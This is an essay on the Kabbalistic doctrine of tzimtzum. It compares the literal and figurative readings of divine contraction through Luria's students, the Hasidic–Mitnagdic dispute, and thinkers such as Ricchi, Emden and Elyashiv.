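# Literal and Figurative Tzimtzum: Does Divine Contraction Leave a Free Space?

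## Background: an infinite God and two camps of readers

Tzimtzum, Hebrew for "contraction" or "withdrawal", is a doctrine of Jewish mysticism about how an infinite God could create anything besides God. Isaac Luria, who taught in the Galilean town of Safed in the sixteenth century, held that creation began when God drew back, and that the worlds came to be in the space this left. His readers have never agreed on what he meant. Some take the withdrawal as real, so that God is in some sense absent from the world. Others hold that God did not withdraw but only became hidden. The two readings have different implications for what a creature is and whether it can do anything on its own.

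### The problem of room

If God has no limit and is everywhere, no place is left for anything else. A finite thing would need a place beyond God's limits or one where God is absent, and there is no such place.

The eighteenth-century rabbi Jacob Emden thought this difficulty should lead even someone who is no Kabbalist to accept contraction. *Tzimtzum*, a lecture from the Israeli religious academy Yeshivat Har Etzion, quotes his reason: "it is impossible to imagine creation any other way". His argument assumes that the world really is something other than God. Several of Luria's interpreters doubted that assumption, which gave them another way to resolve the difficulty.

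The difficulty is that the world seems to act as well as exist. The same lecture observes that before creation God was the only reality and had unlimited freedom, whereas afterwards there is a world that acts with some autonomy. The lecture finds traces of this in Genesis, where God makes the light and only then sees that it is good, as though he had not known beforehand that it would be. It also cites the *Bahir*, an early kabbalistic book, which compares God to a king who digs the foundations of a palace, strikes a spring, and plants a garden instead. These hints are slight, and the lecture interprets them in light of Luria's ideas, but they do convey the kind of world at issue, one that can do something its maker did not dictate.

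Jewish law seems to need such a world too. Ross (2014), in *The Doctrine of "Tzimtzum Shelo Kepshuto" and Its Power*, points out that a life of law presupposes real differences between holy and profane and between good and evil, which an undivided infinite unity would dissolve. A command also needs somebody other than the commander to receive it. Cohen and Wiskind-Elper, in *Theology and Praxis in Hasidism*, quote an eighteenth-century teaching that nobody can act or speak without the Creator's power. They note that this fits badly with a legal system built on free choice, repentance and punishment. If God is present in every deed, including bad ones, it is hard to say whose deed it is.

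A creature needs both room to exist and room to act. An account of tzimtzum may leave room for a creature to exist but not to act, just as a puppet is a separate object from the puppeteer but does nothing by itself.

### Ein Sof, light and the sefirot

Kabbalah is the body of Jewish mystical writing that became important in Provence at the end of the twelfth century, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kabbalah* (1998). Kabbalists wanted a way to speak of God apart from anything God does, but each traditional name refers to some way in which God appears to creatures. After 1200 they began to use *Ein Sof*, "without end", for God in God's own being. Jewish Virtual Library's *Ein-Sof* tentatively traces the term to the circle of the Provençal mystic Isaac the Blind.

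Ein Sof is more remote than the God of the Bible. My Jewish Learning's *The Kabbalistic Conception of God* explains that for these mystics, Ein Sof has no relationship with creatures and is not even the proper object of prayer. People can know and address God only through the ten *sefirot*, the powers through which God acts. The *sefirot* mediate between the infinite and the world, and the lowest, Malkhut ("kingship"), is closest to created things.

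The ten intermediate powers, or sefirot, make the descent from the infinite to the finite more gradual, but they do not explain how it could begin. If Ein Sof fills everything, there is no room for even the first of them. Earlier Kabbalists had described the worlds as emanating, or flowing out, from God. Shuchat writes in *Hasidism* that contraction replaced emanation as the central doctrine in Luria's system.

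Kabbalists also distinguish God's *essence*, meaning God's own being, from the *light* that radiates from it. This distinction allows the light to withdraw while the essence stays, much as someone can shade a lamp without carrying it out of the room. Daat's *Ask The Rabbi* holds that the infinite light went back into its source, leaving a space empty of revealed light, and that the source itself is in that space as it is everywhere. Other readers hold that the essence withdrew as well. Much confusion in the later debate comes from people who say "God contracted" without saying whether they mean the essence or the light.

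### Two older sayings

Long before Luria, Jewish tradition contained two statements about God and place, and every reader of tzimtzum has had to make room for both.

Genesis Rabbah, a rabbinic commentary of late antiquity, discusses an odd phrase in the story of Jacob's flight from his brother, which says that he "encountered the place". The rabbis used *ha-makom*, "the Place", as a name for God. In Sefaria's *Bereshit Rabbah 68:9*, Rav Huna, speaking in the name of Rabbi Ami, asks why, and answers that God "is the place of the world, and His world is not His place". Rabbi Yitzhak draws the same conclusion from a psalm that calls God an abode for us. Rabbi Abba bar Yudan compares God to a warrior on horseback, where the horse is secondary to the rider, not the rider to the horse.

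*The World in God*, a commentary from the Jewish Theological Seminary (JTS) in New York, explains the saying in modern terms. Ordinary things have coordinates, but according to the saying God is the coordinate system, and so has no coordinates rather than all of them at once. The Yeshivat Har Etzion lecture explains that a place bears what is in it and gives it space to exist, and that God does this for the whole world.

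The saying can support two different readings. The lecture takes its second half to mean that God "is not found within this world". Schorsch (1993), in *Behind God's Names*, draws on the first half to conclude that the world is part of God and that people live immersed in God's presence. Emden used the saying as a premise in his argument that contraction must have happened.

The other statement is that no place is empty of God, in Aramaic *leit atar panui mineh*. Sefaria's *Key Kabbalistic Notions* locates this wording in the *Tikkunei Zohar*, a later addition to the literature of the *Zohar*, the central book of Kabbalah. The idea is older. In a passage that hebrewbible.app's *Midrash sobre Êxodo 3:2* reproduces, a gentile asks Rabbi Joshua ben Karhah why God spoke to Moses from a thornbush. The rabbi objects that the man would have asked the same about a carob tree or a sycamore, but then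 answers that God did so to teach that no place lacks the *Shekhinah*, the divine presence, "not even a [lowly] thorn-bush". Schorsch attributes the same lesson to another sage, Rabban Gamliel.

The two sayings are in tension, since according to the first the world does not contain God, and according to the second God is in a thornbush. They do not strictly contradict each other, because a world can be inside God while God is also in each of its parts, as Schorsch evidently believes. Luria's doctrine makes the tension much worse, because a space from which God has withdrawn sounds very like a place empty of God, which the second saying rules out. Anyone who believes in a real withdrawal therefore has to explain what the saying about the thornbush can still mean, and anyone who accepts that saying without qualification has to explain what, if anything, withdrew.

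### Luria and Vital

Luria (1534–1572) is also called the Ari. Later readers argued over versions of his teaching that came from his students, above all from Hayyim Vital (1543–1620), his main disciple and recorder. In outline, the contraction leaves a *vacated space*, a trace of light called the *residue* stays in it, and a thin *line* of light re-enters to form the worlds.

Ross describes Luria as primarily a visionary whose myth drew its power more from symbols than from argument. She reports that he qualified his language about contraction with "as it were", but that some of his students were still troubled. They asked how a timeless God could have a "before" and an "after", how so exalted a being could change, and how any space could be emptied of an infinite presence. Vital also warned readers not to take the descriptions literally, since there are no physical forms above.

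That warning rules out a crude picture of God as a large body that shrinks, but it leaves open whether God is absent from the world in some way unrelated to size or distance. Both readings below are consistent with the warning.

### The two readings

On the *literal reading* (*tzimtzum ki-peshuto*, "according to its plain sense"), God is absent from the vacated space. On the *figurative reading* (*tzimtzum she-lo ki-peshuto*), God is as present there as before and is only hidden from creatures.

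Defenders of the literal reading can affirm *providence*, God's knowledge and government of the world, without saying that God is present in the world, so their reading does not make God indifferent. The figurative reading comes in stronger and weaker forms. The strongest is *acosmism*, the view that only God truly exists and the world has no being of its own.

*Introduction*, an essay on Chabad.org, illustrates the difference with an invented story about Leonardo da Vinci. He is absorbed in a painting that expresses his whole mind, and without really leaving it he makes himself a tomato sandwich. A child later finds the finished painting and half the sandwich, and sees nothing of Leonardo's genius in either. Leonardo's self is in the painting, though the child cannot see it, but it is not in the sandwich, even though he made that too and cared what went into it. The world is like the sandwich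 if tzimtzum is read literally, and like the painting if it is read figuratively.

The story illustrates absence and concealment clearly, but it is biased, since few people would want to be compared to the sandwich. It also leaves out the hardest part of the figurative view. A painting outlasts its painter, but the thinkers who took this view furthest held that the world could not last a moment apart from God.

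The word "literal" can mislead here, because it describes only how someone reads the contraction. Chabad reads the contraction figuratively because it takes literally the older saying that no place is empty of God. Sefaria's guide quotes a Chabad text that calls this saying "truly literal".

### Hasidim and Mitnagdim

The best-known quarrel over these readings took place in eastern Europe in the late eighteenth century. The *Hasidim* were followers of a pietist movement that began with Israel ben Eliezer (c. 1700–1760), the Baal Shem Tov or "master of the good name". He left no books, but his students passed on his teaching that God's glory fills the whole earth, so that a person can serve God through eating, work and ordinary talk as well as through study and prayer. After the Baal Shem Tov's death, Dov Ber, the Maggid (preacher) of Mezeritch, became the movement's leading teacher, and his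 disciples carried it into White Russia and to the borders of Lithuania.

Shneur Zalman of Liadi (1745–1812) founded *Chabad*, a school that greatly values contemplative thought. In the *Tanya* (1797), he rejected the literal reading outright because, he argued, it would attribute bodily events to God.

The critics of the Hasidim became known as the *Mitnagdim*, "opponents". They were strongest in Lithuania, and their leader was Elijah ben Solomon Zalman (1720–1797), the *Vilna Gaon* ("gaon" is a title for an outstanding scholar). The first excommunications of Hasidim came in 1772, and in the 1790s the Gaon had a collection of the Baal Shem Tov's teachings burned in front of the synagogue in Vilna. The Mitnagdim objected to separate prayer houses, a changed liturgy, ecstatic worship and what they saw as contempt for Talmud study. They also feared another messianic heresy like that of Sabbatai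 Zevi a century earlier. The Gaon and his best-known pupil, Hayyim of Volozhin, were deeply versed in Kabbalah, which the Mitnagdim did not oppose.

Histories of the quarrel usually give each camp a single reading of tzimtzum. The Chabad.org essay says that the Hasidim took it figuratively, their opponents took it literally, and this disagreement was the centre of the fight. Orot's *Book Review*, which discusses Avinoam Fraenkel's *Nefesh HaTzimtzum*, says that many if not most historians have assumed something similar.

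There are good reasons to doubt this pairing of camps and readings. The argument is older than both camps; by the Chabad.org essay's own account, it began among Mediterranean Kabbalists in the late 1600s. The pairing would also make Hayyim of Volozhin a literalist, but he wrote that God fills all the worlds uniformly even now, after creation (Sefaria's *Nefesh HaChayim, Gate III.4*). Ross concludes that the two sides agreed on their central theology and differed over how a person should live with it. Shuchat likewise places both Hasidic thinkers and the Gaon's disciples among those who read Luria metaphorically, though his category covers all of Luria's symbolism, not just contraction.

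The Gaon is harder to place, because he left few firsthand statements of his objections. Sedley, in *Differing Views on Tzimtzum*, reports that the Gaon took the contraction literally for God's essence but denied that God's will ever left the world, a position that fits neither label neatly. The two-way division has seemed too coarse even within Chabad. The lecture *God and the World* discusses a letter in which the Lubavitcher Rebbe, a twentieth-century leader of the school, distinguished four approaches to tzimtzum.

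## Luria's account of the withdrawal, step by step

Luria wrote almost nothing, and his students' records of his teaching differ. Hoffman (2021), in *עיון מחודש בסוגיית הצמצום בקבלת האר"י* ("A Renewed Study of Tzimtzum in Luria's Kabbalah"), counts five descriptions of the contraction among them. The best known is Vital's, in *Etz Hayyim* ("Tree of Life"), which he kept revising in Damascus until he died. A later compilation of Vital's writings by the seventeenth-century Kabbalist Meir Poppers now has the same title.

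### From a full light to an empty circle

Vital begins *Etz Hayyim* by asking why God created anything. He answers, in Sefaria's *Sefer Etz Chaim*, that God must be complete in every power and every name, and that some of the names require creatures, since nobody is a lord without servants or merciful without someone to receive mercy. He also asks why the world began when it did, and replies that each world could come only after the one above it.

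Before any of these worlds existed, "a simple higher light filled everything", according to Louis Jacobs's translation in My Jewish Learning's *God’s Withdrawal*, which includes his commentary. The light had no beginning or end and was the same throughout, so there was no room for a void.

Then a will to create arose in this light. Ein Sof contracted at its middle point, and the light drew away from that point in every direction. Jacobs explains that God's majesty would otherwise overpower creatures and absorb them into his being. A homily from the same circle, in Akadem's English version, compares the light to water in a pond when a stone drops in. The water at that spot does not disappear but joins the rest.

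Luria reverses an older use of the word *tzimtzum*. The rabbis had spoken of God contracting his presence into the narrow space between the staves of the ark, by which they meant concentrating it there. In Luria's account, the light leaves a place and gathers around it.

Vital argues that the space left by the contraction had to be circular. The light was uniform, so there was no reason for it to retreat further on one side than on another, and only a circle has an edge that is everywhere the same distance from the centre. But an infinite light has no middle. Jacob Zemah, who edited some of Vital's papers in the 1640s, remarked that a middle exists only after the contraction. On his view, Vital calls the point the middle because that is what it will become. This removes the contradiction, but the contraction, the first event in the story, still depends on a middle that it produces.

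### Before the line enters

At this stage Vital's void has no light in it. Hoffman finds no residue in Vital's account of the contraction, though many summaries of Luria put one here. The idea of a residue comes from Joseph ibn Tabul, another of Luria's students.

Vital says elsewhere that a departing light leaves a trace, but he is describing a much later stage, when lights descend, form vessels and go back up. Each power then leaves an imprint to shine on the power beneath it, as a mother longs for her children. But Malkhut, the lowest, leaves none, because no power stands beneath it. Hoffman infers that withdrawal does not always leave a residue in Vital's system, so we cannot assume that Vital took one for granted in the original void.

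Even without light, the void may not have been empty. Vital writes that the withdrawal left an empty place and "vacant air", but it is unclear what this air is. Earlier Kabbalists had used "air" for the first thing to emanate from God, and sometimes for the emanator. Hoffman suggests that Vital may mean vessels that already existed but had not yet been filled, though he does not settle the question.

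### The line

Ein Sof next sends a single straight line of light down into the void. Vital, in *Sha‘ar ha-hakdamot (The Gate of Introductions)*, describes the line as a small channel and the only connection between the emanator and what emanates from it. Everything in the void receives the infinite light through this channel.

The line has to be thin and stop short of the far side of the void. Its upper end touches the surrounding light, but according to Kabbala Online's *Manifest from Non Manifest*, an adaptation of *Etz Hayyim*, its lower end does not. Vital describes a small gap between the light around the void and the light that the line brings in. If the two lights met, he explains, "everything would return to how it was in the beginning", and there would be only Ein Sof.

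The worlds would perish if too much light entered the void left by the withdrawal, and on Jacobs's explanation they would also perish if none did, since nothing can exist without God's power. The void can therefore hold creatures only while it receives a limited supply of light. Whether or not the withdrawal is taken literally, this differs from a picture in which God leaves and the world carries on alone.

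### Circles, worlds and broken vessels

As the line descends, it forms the sefirot as circles, each surrounding the next "like onionskins", in the words of the edition at Kabbalah Library. The outermost is nearest to Ein Sof and therefore the highest. This world lies at the middle point, about where the light first drew back. It is wholly material because it is as far as possible from the surrounding light.

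The sefirot are also arranged along a straight line, in the form of a human figure. The first such figure is *Adam Kadmon*, "primordial man". Lights stream from its eyes, ears, nose and mouth, and below them come the four worlds: emanation, creation, formation and action. The void now contains the line, the sefirot and the worlds, which all receive the same light.

Then the vessels break. Vital says the ten sefirot first came out as separate points, each with a light and a vessel to hold it. The vessels could not bear the light, and "they were annulled, and they died". He connects the vessels with the kings of Edom in Genesis, who reign and die before Israel has a king. Afterwards God repairs the vessels and joins them into complete figures, or "countenances", that can hold the light.

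Vital explains this detour in a passage headed "In the Name of Another", which suggests that he heard the explanation from a fellow student. God wanted creatures to choose between good and evil and to be rewarded or punished. Good has its root in the light within the vessels, and evil in the broken pieces, called "shells". If the vessels had come out already repaired, everything would have been good, "But then there would not have been any choice". People now raise sparks of holiness out of the shells by good deeds and drive the sparks deeper into them by bad ones.

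In this passage, the contraction makes room for creatures, but they have nothing to choose between until the vessels break. Many modern retellings derive human freedom directly from God's withdrawal and leave out the breaking of the vessels, which Vital thought necessary.

### Ibn Tabul: dust in the sea

In Ibn Tabul's version, by contrast, the original light is not quite simple. The power of judgment (*din*), by which he means limitation, the root of everything finite, is dispersed within it like a grain of dust in a great sea, which does not cloud the water and cannot be felt. He argues that this power must have been there because whatever exists below needs a root above, and an Ein Sof without it would lack something. Hoffman mentions a possible source in Azriel of Gerona, an early Spanish Kabbalist, who held that the infinite must include the root of limit to include everything.

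To create, God gathers these scattered roots of judgment into one place. This makes them perceptible and causes the light to depart. Ibn Tabul compares this to Genesis, where the waters draw back and dry land appears. The contraction thus makes room, but it is also a kind of sorting, and some scholars describe it as a catharsis, or cleansing, of Ein Sof.

The residue stays in the void. Ibn Tabul compares it to the sun's glow, as distinct from the sun itself, and elsewhere calls it a "dark light". Judgment is mixed into it, and the mixture has no form. God then lowers a small *yod*, the smallest Hebrew letter, which stands for a point of light, through a hole the size of a needle's point. A power called the "line of measure" comes down with it and works on the mixture like a hand or a hammer. It separates the judgment from the light and makes the judgment into a vessel for the light, as a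 body is for a soul. The light enters the vessel, and only then does part of the void become completely empty.

The two students therefore give nearly opposite histories of the same space. In Vital's account, the void starts dark and later receives light. In ibn Tabul's, a dim mixture fills the space at first, and the space becomes partly empty once that mixture has been sorted. They also disagree about the line that enters the space. Vital's is a pipe that only carries light, whereas ibn Tabul's line of measure shapes what is already there.

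The difference affects what a creature is made of. In ibn Tabul's account, the finite was always in God but was too faint to notice until the withdrawal revealed it. In *Etz Hayyim*, Ein Sof contains no judgment, and the vessels form from light that thickens as it descends. Hoffman cautions against making the contrast absolute, because ibn Tabul treats judgment as relative, so what counts as judgment at one level can be light to the level below.

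### Which student to believe

Isaiah Tishby, who compared the versions in the early 1940s, thought that ibn Tabul's version was Luria's own and that Vital had hidden it because it put the root of evil in God. He relied on a commentary on the *Zohar* that scholars then attributed to Luria and that closely matched ibn Tabul's version. Yosef Avivi later showed that ibn Tabul had written the commentary himself, so the match doesn't show that the version was Luria's.

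Two later theories trace both versions to Luria. Ronit Meroz argues that his teaching changed from an early view in which Ein Sof contained judgment to a late one in which it was wholly unified. Avivi holds that Luria taught two aspects of a single process, an inner one and a surrounding one. Hoffman objects to both theories. He points out that Vital often reports conflicting things he had heard from Luria on other subjects, and would presumably have done so here if Luria had changed his view. He also finds Avivi's theory implausible because it implies that Luria's two main students did not know their teacher had spoken of two aspects.

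The homily with the stone in the pond supports Avivi's view. It resembles ibn Tabul's version, and a seventeenth-century editor, Nathan Shapira, said that Vital had given it to Solomon Sagis, a scholar of Safed. If so, Vital knew both accounts. Hoffman doubts the attribution because the homily uses ibn Tabul's terms, reads a verse of Ezekiel as he does and spells the word for "diaphragm" the same way. Another Safed scholar, whose papers contained a copy, seems a more likely author.

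Hoffman thinks that Vital preserved Luria's teaching and ibn Tabul extended it. Ibn Tabul says more than once that he is revealing secrets from heaven and adding details he had not heard from his teacher. He also reuses the image of the dust in the water. In an early homily it illustrates the later separation of good from evil, and only afterwards does he apply it to Ein Sof. Vital had ideas of his own too. In *Mevo She'arim* ("Introduction to the Gates") he proposes that the middle point was the root of judgment, but he says this is his opinion and warns readers not to think that any judgment was visible there.

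This is the best-supported of the four accounts, but it depends on trusting the more cautious witness, who may have left things out. We have no direct statement from Luria on whether the void had a residue, and Hoffman calls this account a reasoned conjecture.

### Sarug and Nathan of Gaza

Israel Sarug, who spread Lurianic teaching in Italy around 1600, added a stage before the contraction. In his telling, Ein Sof takes delight in itself, and from this movement the letters of the Torah arise and interweave to form a "garment". Part of the garment then folds up, leaving room for the worlds in a space the letters had already marked out.

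Sarug presented himself as Luria's student. Gershom Scholem, the founder of the modern academic study of Kabbalah, rejected this claim in 1940. Meroz thinks Sarug may have studied with Luria before Vital arrived. Hoffman sides with Scholem and adds that Sarug wrote a commentary on a section of the *Zohar* that Luria had explained in Egypt, but shows no knowledge of Luria's explanation.

Nathan of Gaza (1643–1680), the prophet of the failed messiah Sabbatai Zevi, went much further than ibn Tabul. He distinguished two lights in Ein Sof, one that contains the thought of creating and one that does not. The light with thought withdrew to make room, while the thoughtless light stayed in the void and resisted whatever God tried to build there. The line of light reached only the upper half of the void, and the lower half would remain under the thoughtless light until the messiah entered it. In Nathan's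 account, creatures therefore live in a space where something in God opposes their presence. Most rabbis condemned his movement as heresy, and his doctrine is poor evidence for what Luria taught, but it shows how much can depend on what the withdrawal is thought to have left behind.

### How literally did Luria speak?

Hoffman, citing Meroz, notes that Vital and ibn Tabul describe the contraction without softening it with "as it were" (*kivyakhol*), though the phrase appears in another Lurianic book, *Hathalat ha-Hokhmah* ("The Beginning of Wisdom"). Luria is commonly said to have softened his language about contraction with this phrase, and Ross reports this too. Vital does use it in the opening chapter of *Etz Hayyim*, but there it qualifies the idea that God would be incomplete without a world.

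One digest of Luria's teaching goes further and calls the matter "a parable and a likeness" for understanding how the worlds came to be. Hoffman believes this is the only statement from Luria's students that favours a figurative reading. It is weak support because the words follow a remark that the air in the void did not really split, so they may refer only to the splitting. Avivi attributes the digest to Vital, while Hoffman attributes it to Mas'ud Azulai, a Safed scholar who mixed Vital's teaching with ibn Tabul's.

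Poppers, by contrast, writes in a note to Vital's *Etz Hayyim* that Vital and ibn Tabul seem to him to have understood from their teacher that the contraction is literal. Naor, in *Bridging the Kabbalistic Gap*, cites the scholar Menachem Kallus's opinion that this is the earliest known discussion of the question. Poppers knew these writings as well as anyone, but he was born about 1624, after Vital's death, and was giving his impression of them.

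The modern scholars Rachel Elior, Rivka Schatz-Uffenheimer and Yehuda Liebes understand them the same way. They argue that Luria's Kabbalah describes the upper worlds as they really are, rather than through allegory. That would explain why his students cared whether the void was round and whether a line or a letter entered it.

Drob, by contrast, argues in *Tzimtzum (Contraction/Concealment)* that a physical contraction is impossible, because space itself comes into being only through tzimtzum. He prefers to think of tzimtzum as a limit on knowledge. An unlimited mind sees at once that 21/3 and 126/18 are both 7, while a limited one sees two different things. In the same way, God's unity looks to creatures like a world of many objects. Like Vital's own warning against imagining physical forms in the divine realm, Drob's argument still leaves room for a real withdrawal that was not a movement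 through space.

The students also left unclear what withdrew. Vital writes of Ein Sof, "He withdrew Himself and His light distanced itself into its surroundings", but does not explain how God and the light are related. The Kabbala Online translation, in which God contracts "His Infinite Essence", is more specific than the Hebrew, which uses the ordinary word for "himself". Ibn Tabul is more explicit in some of his writings, where he says that nobody can speak of the Creator's own essence and treats Ein Sof as a first expansion from it. On that view, the contraction could be entirely literal without affecting God's essence.

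The students probably believed that something real had happened in the divine light. But their accounts of the contraction do not settle whether God's essence is absent from the world.

### An exile, or an older idea

In *Major Trends in Jewish Mysticism* (1941), Scholem suggested that the contraction is a kind of exile. Before God reveals anything, he withdraws into himself and leaves a place where he had been. Scholem linked this to the expulsion of the Jews from Spain in 1492, which in his view had made exile the central fact of Jewish life. He thought this led Luria's generation to see exile even in God.

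Moshe Idel has argued that the idea has a longer history, tracing it through Spanish Kabbalah back to a commentary on the *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Formation") by Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi. Bracha Sack found the concept in Moses Cordovero, the leading Kabbalist of Safed just before Luria, and Dalia Hoshen traced it to the earliest rabbis. If Spanish Kabbalists already spoke of contraction two centuries before the Jews were expelled from Spain, the expulsion cannot have produced the idea.

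How far this weakens Scholem's position depends on whether the older authors meant the same thing as Luria. Hoffman thinks Cordovero did not. Cordovero spoke of God withdrawing his presence and providence from people below, but when he applied the word "tzimtzum" to the upper worlds, he meant that God fits the flow of light to what can receive it. His "place" concerns what someone can grasp, while Luria's is a place that Ein Sof clears. Nahmanides described the light concentrating into a handbreadth. The word and some of the images are therefore old, but the emptying of a space within the infinite seems to be Luria's own idea.

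Scholem's reading may explain why the idea of contraction appealed to people who had lived through exile or grown up with its memory, but it has less support as an account of what Vital wrote. Vital says the contraction was needed to make a place where the worlds could stand, and he does not describe it as a loss to God.

Vital and ibn Tabul both place the void within the infinite light, which surrounds it on every side, so neither puts it outside God. Vital describes one moment when the void holds no light, while ibn Tabul says some light is always there. In both accounts, light from Ein Sof enters the void before any creature exists in it.

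## The literal reading: God's essence is absent and governs from outside

Luria's students left it unclear whether God's essence had withdrawn from the void or only God's light. Immanuel Hai Ricchi (born 1688), an Italian Kabbalist who had studied in Safed, took the contraction literally. He argued in *Yosher Levav* ("Uprightness of Heart"), published in Amsterdam in 1737, that the essence had withdrawn. He also wrote *Mishnat Hasidim*, a popular digest of Luria's system.

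### The king at the window

Ricchi's main argument is that it would dishonour God if his own being filled the world, because it would then also fill the world's dirt and waste. Chabadpedia's *The First Tzimtzum*, an article from a school that rejects his view, quotes his complaint that God would be present "in the lowly physical things that are not honorable and even in the despised". In Ricchi's view, God has left the space where the world is and supervises it from outside, like "a king looking through his window at a matter of filth", who can see the filth and have it cleared away without standing in it.

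Others share Ricchi's worry. In *On where God isn't*, Lebens (2020) takes up the novelist Milan Kundera's suggestion that excrement poses a special problem for belief in God, and uses Jewish sources to develop it into a philosophical problem. Jewish law forbids praying in unclean places or putting a mezuzah, the small scroll on a doorpost, in a place of disgrace. According to Chabadpedia, the Vilna Gaon's side cited such laws as proof of a literal contraction. But the laws don't seem to prove this, since a subject might refuse to petition the king in a latrine out of respect, even if the king could hear him there.

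The argument also assumes that being present in a place exposes God to whatever is there. A king who steps in filth gets dirty because he has a body, but if God has no body, it is hard to see how being present in a dunghill could affect him. Ricchi's critics accused him of giving God a body by making him contract, but he could reply that they did the same by spreading him through physical things. Neither accusation settles which side is right. Ricchi admitted that he held the literal reading because it sat more easily with his heart, not because philosophical inquiry had led him to it.

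### Providence in place of presence

Ricchi still had to explain the old saying that no place is empty of God. He took it to mean that no place is empty of God's providence. God's knowledge and supervision reach everywhere, in varying degrees, while his essence stays outside. On this view, God can know a thornbush and keep it alive without being in it.

A Hasidic teaching shows what the literal reading would change in practice. Derher (2020), a Chabad magazine, quotes advice for someone whose prayers are disturbed by a non-Jew talking nearby. The worshipper should reflect that God arranged the interruption by providence, and that the words come from the Shekhinah, the divine presence, which rests in the speaker's mouth to rouse the worshipper to pray harder. Ricchi could accept that God arranged the interruption, but not that God's own being was in the speaker's mouth.

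People do speak this way about rulers, whose authority can extend to towns they have never visited. But the Aramaic saying is about God himself and does not mention his care, so Ricchi has to supply the word. He also has to assume that God's knowledge can reach a place where God's being is absent, which Shneur Zalman disputed in the *Tanya*.

### A mystery that Ricchi accepted on tradition

Ricchi admitted that he did not know how an infinite God could withdraw. In chapter 13 of *Yosher Levav*, he writes, "I have no knowledge of how He can contract Himself", since no space was empty of God (translated by Fraenkel in *Rabbi Chaim Volozhin's Motivation to Write Nefesh HaChaim*). He attributes this ignorance to his own deficiency.

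He went further and denied that reason could have discovered the contraction. Chabadpedia reports his view that God's power is unlimited, so God could have created a world without contracting. On this view, we know of the contraction only because Luria taught it, so we should not expect to work out how it happened by reason.

This means Ricchi does not have to supply a mechanism, but it weakens the original reason for contraction, which was to explain how a finite world could have room to exist beside an infinite God. If God could have made room without withdrawing, the withdrawal is no longer the solution to that problem, and the only evidence that it happened is Luria's teaching. Ricchi thought that *Etz Hayyim* supported him, but the students' records show that Luria's words do not clearly say that God's essence left.

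An appeal to mystery can excuse Ricchi for not knowing how God withdrew, but it is weaker against the objection that a withdrawal of the infinite is a contradiction. If that objection is right, there is no way God could have withdrawn.

### The disputed sentence in chapter 15

Two chapters later, Ricchi seems to qualify his position. He writes that relative to us "it is as if there was no Tzimtzum", so we can call the contraction non-literal. Relative to Ein Sof, he writes, it is literal.

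Bezalel Naor and Avinoam Fraenkel disagree about what this sentence means. Fraenkel, who has translated both Hayyim of Volozhin and Ricchi's opponent Joseph Ergas into English, believes that nearly all the major Kabbalists agree about contraction once we distinguish the points of view they are describing. On his account, literalists like Ricchi are describing the point of view of creatures, from which God is absent. Naor objects that Ricchi "clearly writes the opposite". In the sentence, the contraction is literal for Ein Sof and non-literal for us, and Naor thinks that reversing this badly distorts Ricchi's words.

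Fraenkel replies that Naor has taken the sentence out of context. Ricchi begins chapter 15 by saying that the contraction itself was literal, but that the way it was applied can be called non-literal. He is discussing the residue of light that remains in the void after the withdrawal. This residue is more intense than anything a creature could imagine, so creatures could not tell it apart from Ein Sof, and for them it is as if nothing had withdrawn. Compared with Ein Sof, however, the residue is like something physical. Fraenkel thinks Ricchi gives his general position in chapter 13, where he says that God's own perspective is unknowable and that the removal is literal from ours.

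Fraenkel seems to be right about the subject of the sentence. Ricchi is comparing the strength of two lights, much as one might say that a person who can't look at the sun would not notice if it dimmed by half. He is not proposing that contraction is true for one observer and false for another.

But this doesn't establish Fraenkel's larger claim, because even on his explanation, Ricchi says that the contraction is literal relative to Ein Sof. Ricchi doesn't retract this in chapter 13, where he admits only that he can't understand how God contracts. Naor therefore has the stronger case that Ricchi believed in a real withdrawal.

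In the same passage, Ricchi also writes that God's essence is gone from the void, but that the residue that remains would overwhelm any creature that perceived it. A creature there could not notice that the essence was missing, so people need not experience Ricchi's absent God as absent. The residue may also help with the argument from honour. If it is like a physical thing beside Ein Sof, then its presence among low things does not put God's own being there.

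### Emden and the pump

Jacob Emden thought Ricchi had overcomplicated something obvious. In *Mitpahat Sefarim* (1768), which Naor quotes, he says that contraction must be literal and calls this "one of the a priori assumptions for the believer in our holy religion". In his view, only heretics who deny that the world was created could think otherwise. Emden was a fierce enemy of the followers of Sabbatai Zevi, so his support also counts against the idea that only Sabbatians took the contraction literally.

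He argues that because God is infinite, there is no room for a world until God empties a place for it. A believer in creation can hardly deny that the world is something other than God, so anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion will probably have to question whether God's presence keeps other things out.

Emden compared the void to the vacuum that a pump creates. The comparison fits Luria's story in some ways, since the pump produces an emptiness and air still surrounds the vessel. It also makes absence seem ordinary and intelligible, whereas Ricchi had treated it as a mystery.

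However, air keeps other things out of a place because air is a body. If God is not a body, it isn't obvious that he takes up room that a stone would need. The air that a pump removes also goes somewhere else, but Ein Sof already fills everything, so it has nowhere else to go. The comparison makes it seem natural that God's presence should keep other things out only by treating God as something that occupies space, which a figurative reader would deny.

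The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham (2025) makes a similar claim without the pump. Asked whether contraction is necessary, he answers that it is if God is infinite. He agrees with his questioner that the alternative would be a logical contradiction, not merely something we fail to understand. Many philosophers would deny that even an omnipotent being can make a contradiction true, so the common reply that God can do anything would not help here.

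Abraham and Emden held almost the reverse of Ricchi's position. Ricchi thought God could have created without contracting, and that we know only from tradition that he did contract. Emden thought any believer could see that God must have contracted. Emden's proof fails if Ricchi is right about God's power, but if the proof works, Ricchi didn't need to rely on tradition.

Emden's argument would also require God's essence to withdraw, not just the light. If only the light left the void, the place would still be full of God, and the world would still have no room. Someone could reply that the world can share a place with God's essence, but that would mean rejecting Emden's premise that God's presence keeps other things out.

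### Elyashiv and the reality of the world

Shlomo Elyashiv (1841–1926), a Kabbalist of the Mitnagdic school, is usually called the Leshem after his main work, *Leshem Shevo ve-Ahlamah*. According to Naor, he wrote in his book and in letters to a fellow Kabbalist, Naftali Herz Weidenbaum, that he shared the literal interpretation given in *Yosher Levav*. Notes printed with one of the Vilna Gaon's commentaries contain a figurative interpretation of the contraction, but Elyashiv cast doubt on them and kept to the literal one.

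Elyashiv distrusted figurative readings of Kabbalah in general. He thought its images describe real and lasting things in the upper worlds, and he disliked contemporaries who turned them into accounts of events in this world. He understood that these interpreters wanted to avoid giving God a body, but he thought their readings were no longer about Kabbalah's actual subject.

Elyashiv argued that if contraction had never happened, everything would still be the simple light of Ein Sof, and the world we seem to see would be an illusion. He said that this conclusion contradicts our senses and, more seriously, the whole Torah. If a sin is only an illusion, he asked, why should anyone be punished for it?

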